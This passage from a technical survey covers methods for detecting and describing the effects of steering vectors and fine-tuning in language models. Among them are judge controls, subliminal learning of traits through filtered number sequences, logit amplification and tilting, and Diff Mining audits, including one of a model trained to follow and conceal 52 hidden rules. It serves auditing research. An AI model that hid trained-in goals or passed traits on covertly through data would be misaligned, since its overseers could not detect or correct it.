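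1. Hide which set is steered. Call the sets A and B, assign the names at random, and leave the vector's name and strength out of both prompts. This rules out expectations based on labels. It doesn't stop a judge from recognising damaged text, which is why the questions should also alternate between "better" and "worse".

2. Swap the order. Show the verifier every pair both ways round and count a verdict that changes as no preference. This stops position bias from favouring either set. It does nothing about length or leniency.

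3. Compare two unsteered sets. Generate two sets of answers to the same prompts without the vector, pretend that one is steered, and run the whole procedure. Every difference the proposer reports is then a product of chance or its own habits. If it drafts 60 descriptions and the threshold is 0.05, about three should pass. If ten pass, something in the test is wrong, such as a fixed order or an overlap between drafting and testing samples. This control can't reveal errors that occur only on steered text.

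4. Compare with random vectors. Adjust each random vector until it changes the next-token probabilities as much as the real one does, then measure the description's score on its output. With 19 random vectors, the real one has a 1 in 20 chance of scoring highest if there is nothing special about it. This rules out effects that come from disturbing the model in any direction, such as the narrower vocabulary that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also got from random vectors.

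5. Use a different model as the verifier. This guards against descriptions that appeal only to the model that wrote them, as in the Flan-T5 experiment. It helps less if the two models make similar mistakes.

6. Check some verdicts by hand. The reader shouldn't know which set a response came from, and should see responses that the verifier accepted and rejected from both sets. In the example of the gloomy vector, about 31% of the steered answers that the verifier accepted really contain a warning, compared with 47% of the unsteered ones. Multiplying these shares by the reported rates of 26% and 17% gives 8% for both sets, and the effect disappears.

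A panel of verifiers is a weak safeguard when its members tend to make the same errors. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time. But *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* estimated error correlations of about 0.7 within panels of MiniMax models and above 0.9 within panels of Qwen models. Under that study's statistical model, a correlation of 0.7 lowers the majority's accuracy to about 80.5%. Panels that mix models from different companies may do better, but *Beyond Consensus* found that ordinary voting didn't fix agreeableness bias. Using a small set of human labels to estimate and correct each judge's errors worked better.

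Checking by hand is the only one of these controls that can expose a bias that every available model shares and that affects steered text more than unsteered text. But people have biases too. Zhong and colleagues warn that crowdworkers who associate women with family life might read family into women's accounts of happy moments. If the verifier learned the same association from human writing, the workers would agree with it, and their agreement would seem to confirm the description.

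## Effects that do not show in the samples

Even an unbiased judge can describe only effects that appear in the samples and that it can recognise. When no description passes, the vector may do very little, or the samples may not reveal its effect. The table lists four ways the second can happen.

| Kind of effect | Example | Would more samples on the same prompts help? |
|---|---|---|
| Rare | Harmful advice in 3.4% of answers | Yes |
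| Absent on the prompts tried | Assuming that the user is a woman | No |
| Spread thinly over many word choices | "Perhaps" appears a little more often | Yes, if someone counts the words |
| Present in the text, but nobody can name it | A hidden watermark | No |

Effects spread thinly across many outputs are easy to underestimate. Suppose a vector raises the use of "perhaps" from 2 to 2.4 times per 1,000 words. Twenty 200-word answers would contain it about 8 times without steering and 10 times with it, and no reader would notice. A thousand unsteered answers would contain it about 400 times and a thousand steered ones about 480 times, a difference of 2.7 standard errors. A simple program could find this difference, but only if someone thought to count that word.

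From the outside these cases can look the same. None of the 135 Persona descriptions of the model trained to forget Harry Potter passed, and that alone doesn't show whether the change was rare, thinly spread or missing from those prompts. An investigator who runs the model can narrow it down by comparing probabilities. For a steered response y to a prompt x, let

L(y) = log p(y | x; v, α) − log p(y | x)

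L is positive if steering made the response more likely. If L is near zero for every response, either the vector hardly affects these prompts or its effect is too rare to have appeared in the samples. If L grows steadily with length in most responses, the effect is spread over many tokens. A rare behaviour should produce a few high values among many low ones. For example, if steering raises the rate of a behaviour from 0.01% to 1%, the responses that show it become about 100 times as likely, so their L is around log 100, or 4.6. It therefore makes sense to read the responses with the highest L first, although L does not show whether the effect has a name.

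### Traits hidden in number sequences

The clearest evidence that text can carry a trait no reader can identify comes from *subliminal learning*, which Alex Cloud and co-workers described in 2025. They told a language model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. When they trained a second copy of the model on those numbers, it came to prefer owls too.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, traced this effect to steering vectors. Their main experiments used two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma 3 4B. In one experiment, the teacher generated number sequences under a system prompt that said it loved cats and thought about them all the time. The researchers then had Claude Haiku 4.5 look for sequences with any link to cats so that they could remove them. Its strict instructions mentioned the numbers 9 (for nine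 lives), 18 (the hours a cat sleeps in a day) and 99 97 116, which spells "cat" in ASCII.

The students trained on 10,000 sequences and then answered 50 questions such as "Name your favorite animal using only one word." The Qwen students answered "cat" 67.7% of the time on average, up from 2.0% before training. The result varied a lot between the six training runs, with a 95% confidence interval from 49% to 86%.

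Blank and colleagues computed two vectors to see what the student had learned. The teacher's vector is the average change in its activations when the cat prompt replaces a neutral one. The student's vector is the average change in its activations from before to after training, with a neutral prompt both times. The two vectors became closely aligned during training. In a student trained on numbers from a teacher with a neutral prompt, the similarity between the vectors stayed at about 0.1.

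They then removed the system prompt and steered the teacher with the prompt's vector instead. They also filtered the numbers it produced, and students trained on them named cats about 20 times as often as the untrained model did, or roughly 40% of the time if the untrained rate was again about 2%. When they kept the cat prompt but removed the vector's direction from the teacher's activations, students picked up almost none of the preference.

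Blank and colleagues explain this by distinguishing a vector's effects that would make sense in any model, such as mentioning cats, from those specific to one model, such as making certain digits slightly more likely. Filtering removes the first kind and leaves the second. Each remaining sequence pushes the student only slightly in the vector's direction, but the pushes are consistent and add up over thousands of sequences. Once the student has learned the vector, it also has the preference for cats.

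This would also explain why the trait doesn't pass between different models, since the same digits have no connection with cats in another model. A Qwen student trained on numbers from OLMo, another open model, named cats only 1.2% of the time. Even Qwen models of other sizes learned nothing measurable from the 7-billion-parameter teacher.

The numbers contain a lot of evidence about the cat prompt. Blank and colleagues measured how well Qwen predicted the teacher's numbers with and without the prompt. The prompt raised the log-probability of each token by 0.141 on average. Over 100 tokens this adds up to 14.1, or odds of more than a million to one that the teacher had the prompt. Steering with the vector at a single position, without the prompt, gave about a third of that improvement per token. Anyone with the model and the prompt could therefore easily identify the source of the numbers,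 but a reader with only the numbers can't make this comparison.

Students acquired traits from numbers, from computer code, and from paraphrases of ordinary instructions, where the teacher had been told to preserve the meaning. Undoing the change along the student's vector removed more than half, but not all, of the Qwen student's new behaviour. The effect was much weaker in Gemma. In the language models tested, the preference transferred only when training adjusted a small set of added weights, not when it adjusted the whole model.

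### What this means for a description

A proposer that read only the filtered numbers could not arrive at "prefers cats", however many sequences it read. The steered numbers might still differ from the unsteered ones in some other describable way, such as containing more repeated digits. Haiku looked for links to cats in one sequence at a time and did not compare the two sets. So the experiment shows that the trait was not visible in the text, but it does not rule out a describable difference between the two sets of numbers.

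Subliminal learning doesn't prove that some vectors have effects that are hard or impossible to describe in words. An investigator who has the vector can steer the model and ask about its favourite animal. Blank and colleagues did this with vectors for 16 animals. The more often steering made Qwen name an animal, the more often the student named it too (a correlation of 0.75). Steering never made the model name raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and the students didn't learn to prefer them either. The traits that students learned from the numbers were mostly ones that a simple question to the steered model could bring out.

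Blank and colleagues steered teachers with several random vectors, and the students learned those vectors too. The researchers didn't look for changes in the students' behaviour on ordinary prompts, so it is unknown whether such a vector has any effect that someone could name. They also built vectors for baby talk and young people's slang, but the steered teachers used these styles less than 20% of the time. The students learned these vectors without picking up the styles, so the vectors' names would have been poor descriptions of their effects.

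### Stronger steering can change the effect

Increasing the steering strength can make a faint effect easier to see and takes no extra compute, but the stronger effect may not be a larger version of the original one. Blank and colleagues found that very strong steering made a model name the chosen animal whatever the question, even when they asked for its least favourite. At that strength, "answers 'cat' to any question about animals" is a better description than "prefers cats". To avoid this, they also asked questions that a model that liked the animal should not answer with its name, and used only strengths at which the steered model named the animal in less than 10% of its answers to those questions.

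Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also reported a switch, from disclaimers to a "we" voice. Because of such changes, a description drafted at a higher steering strength still has to pass a test at the normal strength.

Strong steering can reveal a behaviour in fewer responses, but it doesn't reduce the number needed to confirm that the vector also has this effect at the normal strength. If the normal strength raises the behaviour from 1% to 2% of responses, for example, confirming the increase takes about 2,300 steered and 2,300 unsteered responses, even with a perfect verifier.

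### Amplifying a difference in probabilities

Another option is to leave the vector as it is and exaggerate its effect on the choice of each token. Santiago Aranguri and Tom McGrath introduced this method, *logit-difference amplification*, in 2025 for comparing two versions of a model. Let p₀(t) and p₁(t) be the two versions' probabilities for the next token t, given the same text so far. The amplified model uses

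log p_λ(t) = log p₀(t) + λ [log p₁(t) − log p₀(t)] − log Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. For a steering vector, p₀ would be the unsteered model and p₁ the steered one. Then λ = 0 gives the unsteered model, λ = 1 gives the steered one, and larger values continue in the same direction. Negative values go the other way and exaggerate whatever the vector suppresses.

The effect grows exponentially with λ. Suppose steering raises a token's probability from 0.1% to 0.2% and lowers all the others by the same small proportion. The token's probability is about 3% with λ = 5 and about 51% with λ = 10, so a token that would appear once in 500 attempts with ordinary steering appears in about half of them with λ = 10.

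Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) used this method to measure failures too rare to count directly (*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*). In their main example, they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to write code that compares two secret strings safely. The model fails if it writes an ordinary comparison, whose running time can leak information about the secret. Two thousand attempts typically produced no failures from either the original or the fine-tuned model.

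Because fine-tuning had made failures rarer, the researchers amplified in the opposite direction, away from the fine-tuned model and past the original. At λ = −4.5, 124 of 1,024 attempts failed. They measured the failure rate at four settings, fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the rates, and extended it to estimate the rates for the original and fine-tuned models. Both estimates were within a factor of about 2.5 of the true rates. The four measurements took 4,096 attempts, about 87 times fewer than direct counting.

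Reichherzer and colleagues say that some of this accuracy was luck. Their full method needs only one amplified set, because how quickly the failure rate changes with λ can be estimated from the token probabilities of the failures. In 37 of 41 tests, its estimate was within a factor of three of the direct measurement.

They also estimated rates by reweighting the amplified samples, which would suit a description of a steering vector. If yᵢ is one of n amplified responses, the rate at which a description d is true of ordinary steered responses is approximately

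(1/n) Σ w(yᵢ), summed over the responses for which d is true

where w(yᵢ) is the response's probability under ordinary steering divided by its probability under amplification. For example, if 120 of 1,000 amplified responses fit the description and their average weight is 0.001, the estimated rate is 0.012%. Doing the same for the unsteered model gives the other half of Δ(d).

Reweighting was the more accurate method for short pieces of code that could fail in only one way. On longer functions, where failures took several forms, it was sometimes very inaccurate because amplification did not always reproduce all of them. Amplified samples could similarly mislead a proposer by showing only one form of a behaviour.

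These experiments compared fine-tuned models, but the method requires only two sets of token probabilities, which the steered and unsteered models provide. It runs the model twice for every token, and the investigator has to find a suitable λ. If λ is too large, the text becomes incoherent, and a behaviour whose words are very improbable may not appear at any λ below that point. The same λ can also have quite different effects for different pairs of models, so a value that worked for one vector may not work for another.

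### Tilting the model towards a suspected behaviour

If the investigator already suspects a particular behaviour, there is a more direct way to bring it out. Skapars and Manino (2026), in *BLOOM-WILT*, mix a model's usual probabilities with those it has when a prompt asks for the behaviour. Each possible next token t gets the score

log p(t) + β log p_s(t)

where p is the model's ordinary probability and p_s is its probability with a system prompt that asks for the behaviour and a short opening phrase that leads into it. A token scores well only if it is plausible both with and without the request. Skapars and Manino also rule out tokens that the ordinary model finds too unlikely. They call this *logit tilting*. Unlike logit-difference amplification, it combines two distributions instead of exaggerating the gap between them.

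Skapars and Manino measured how many ordinary replies it takes to match one tilted reply. They used 100 invented conversations for each of six combinations of a model and a behaviour. The models were small, and the behaviours included political bias and encouraging self-harm. A judge scored one tilted reply to each message. Skapars and Manino then generated ordinary replies to the same messages, kept the best one for each, and increased the number until the average score was as high as for the tilted replies. This took between 11 and 898 ordinary replies per message, with a median of 48.5.

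It was hard to predict where in this range a behaviour would fall. For Qwen3.5-4B, the gap between an ordinary reply and a tilted one was similar for political bias (48 points) and encouraging self-harm (44 points), but closing it took 63 replies for political bias and 898 for encouraging self-harm. A behaviour that looks moderately uncommon in a small sample can therefore be extremely hard to find in its strong form.

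Tilting can't reveal an unknown effect, because someone has to name the behaviour first. It also brings out the behaviour in a model that has no steering vector, so to learn about a vector, an investigator would have to tilt the steered and unsteered models in the same way and compare the results. Even then, the tilted replies show what the model can produce, not how often it does so. Skapars and Manino found that the high-scoring replies from ordinary sampling differed from those that tilting produced. They built the method to find examples of failures for developers to study, and it seems better suited to that than to measuring a vector's effect.

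### Finding tokens the model never wrote

The remaining methods look at probabilities or activations before any text appears. *Diff Mining*, which Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, introduced for fine-tuned models, runs two versions of a model on the same existing text and compares their logits. For a token t after a piece of text c, let

Δℓ(t, c) = ℓ₁(t, c) − ℓ₀(t, c)

where ℓ₁ is the logit in the changed model and ℓ₀ the logit in the original. At each position, the method lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose most. It then ranks all tokens by how often they appear on these lists. The recommended settings use the first 30 positions of 1,000 web texts, which gives 30,000 lists.

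Comparing steered and unsteered logits directly can reveal changes that a reader would miss in any realistic number of samples. Suppose a token has a probability of one in a million, and steering raises its logit by 3 while the others stay the same. The token becomes about 20 times as likely, but its probability is still only one in 50,000, so a reader would see it about once in 100 answers of 500 tokens. Its rise in the ranking of tokens could still be obvious.

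Kocher and colleagues tried the method on a model that had picked up a preference for cats from training on number sequences. On ordinary web text, "cats" was among the 100 most boosted tokens at 11.7% of positions and ranked first. "Cat", "kitten" and "kitty" were also in the top ten, along with some fragments of computer code. The preference was visible in the trained model's probabilities even on text unrelated to cats, although the training data had shown no sign of it.

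A harder test used Llama 3.3 70B, a larger open model that other researchers had trained to follow 52 unusual rules, such as including chocolate in recipes, and then to conceal them. The rules were supposedly preferences of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. A single run of Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of the rules.

A boosted token is only a clue to what the steering vector does. "Chocolate" suggests something fairly close to the truth, but "Kotlin", the name of a programming language, came from a rule about one technical feature of that language, which nobody could have worked out from the word. To find the rule, the investigator would have to generate steered samples on requests for Kotlin code and describe those in the usual way.

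The choice of text matters, as the choice of prompts does, because the method can miss an effect that is absent on the texts tried. On a multilingual collection, Diff Mining found words for colours, which pointed to a rule about answers in Spanish. On mathematics problems it found "odds", which came from a rule about how to write probabilities. Neither the colour words nor "odds" appeared among the top tokens on English web text. Running the method on another collection takes little compute because the model doesn't have to write anything.

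Kempf and colleagues had also compared next-token probabilities and found mostly trivial differences in formatting. The better results here may come from counting tokens over thousands of positions, which favours changes that recur in many contexts over large changes at a few positions. For a steering vector, one would compare the model's logits on the same text with and without the vector. This seems a good way to look for thinly spread effects, since it checks the whole vocabulary and nobody has to guess which words to count.

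### An agent with steered samples and token lists

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, combined evidence from inside a fine-tuned model with steered text to find out what it had been trained on without seeing the training data. They ran the fine-tuned model and its original version on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. Each average is a difference-of-means vector, except that the two means come from different models run on the same texts.

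They interpreted each of these vectors by converting it directly into a list of related tokens, and also by using it to steer the fine-tuned model on 20 ordinary requests, at the highest strength that still gave coherent text. When asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model that had learned a preference for cats from numbers produced something about "cozy cat coffee", and a model trained on false baking advice gave a cake recipe.

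An agent based on GPT-5 then received the token lists, along with one steered and one unsteered answer to each request, both cut off at 200 characters. It could also ask both models up to five questions before describing what the training was about. Other agents received only ordinary answers to the same 20 requests, but could ask up to 50 questions. A grading model scored each agent's description from 1 to 5, where 2 meant the agent had identified the broad subject or purpose of the training. The table shows the results for 33 models, each with a narrow training objective.

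| Evidence | Questions allowed | Score of 2 or more | Score of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token lists and steered samples | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Token lists and steered samples | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agents with the extra evidence did much better, even when they couldn't ask anything, but they found the details much less often than the general subject. For example, to score 4 or more on a model trained on false facts about baking, an agent had to name specific facts and not only the topic.

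The comparison doesn't show how much the steered samples contributed, because the agents received them together with the token lists. Some separate evidence suggests that the samples were informative. Using text embeddings, Minder and colleagues found that the steered text was much more similar to the training data than the unsteered text was. (They left out the cat model, whose training data contained only numbers.) In its report on the cat model, the agent mentioned that steering had turned answers to neutral requests into answers about animals. But "cat" was also near the top of its token list, so the agent might have reached the same conclusion without the samples.

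The results were weaker for broader training. Minder and colleagues compared three models with versions of them trained for general conversation, and found no clear trace of that training in either the tokens or the steered text. The only possible trace was a group of seven Chinese phrases at a single position in one model, and it was unclear whether they were related to the training.

Models trained to interpret medical images, food or satellite pictures were in between. Their training left faint traces, and an agent that saw these traces but asked no questions did better than one that asked 50 questions without seeing them. The agent that saw the traces did worse when it was allowed five questions. It often mentioned the right subject at first, then got distracted by describing imaginary pictures to the two models, which gave similar answers.

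Mixing unrelated text into narrow training data had a similar effect. Adding a tenth as much ordinary web text weakened the traces considerably, and with equal amounts no agent averaged more than 2. Minder and colleagues suspect that narrow training leaves clear traces because every example shares a subject, so keeping that subject active all the time can improve the model's predictions. They tested this by undoing the average change in the fine-tuned model's activations, which made its predictions on the training data worse. Such a constant shift helps less when the data is more varied.

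Diff Mining worked better than the activation method when the training data included unrelated text. In a set of models trained on false facts about baking, it found more relevant tokens at every mixture, including one with twice as much unrelated text as baking text. Agents that saw its tokens also scored higher. But Kocher and colleagues tested only one small model in this comparison, and they used the weaker of Minder and colleagues' two ways of turning activations into tokens, so the gap may be smaller with the stronger one.

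Steering resembles narrow training in one respect, because it adds the same vector at every position where it acts. These methods should therefore work better when the vector has a single theme, such as cats. A vector that affects different prompts in different ways may be more like broad training and impossible to summarise in a short list of tokens.
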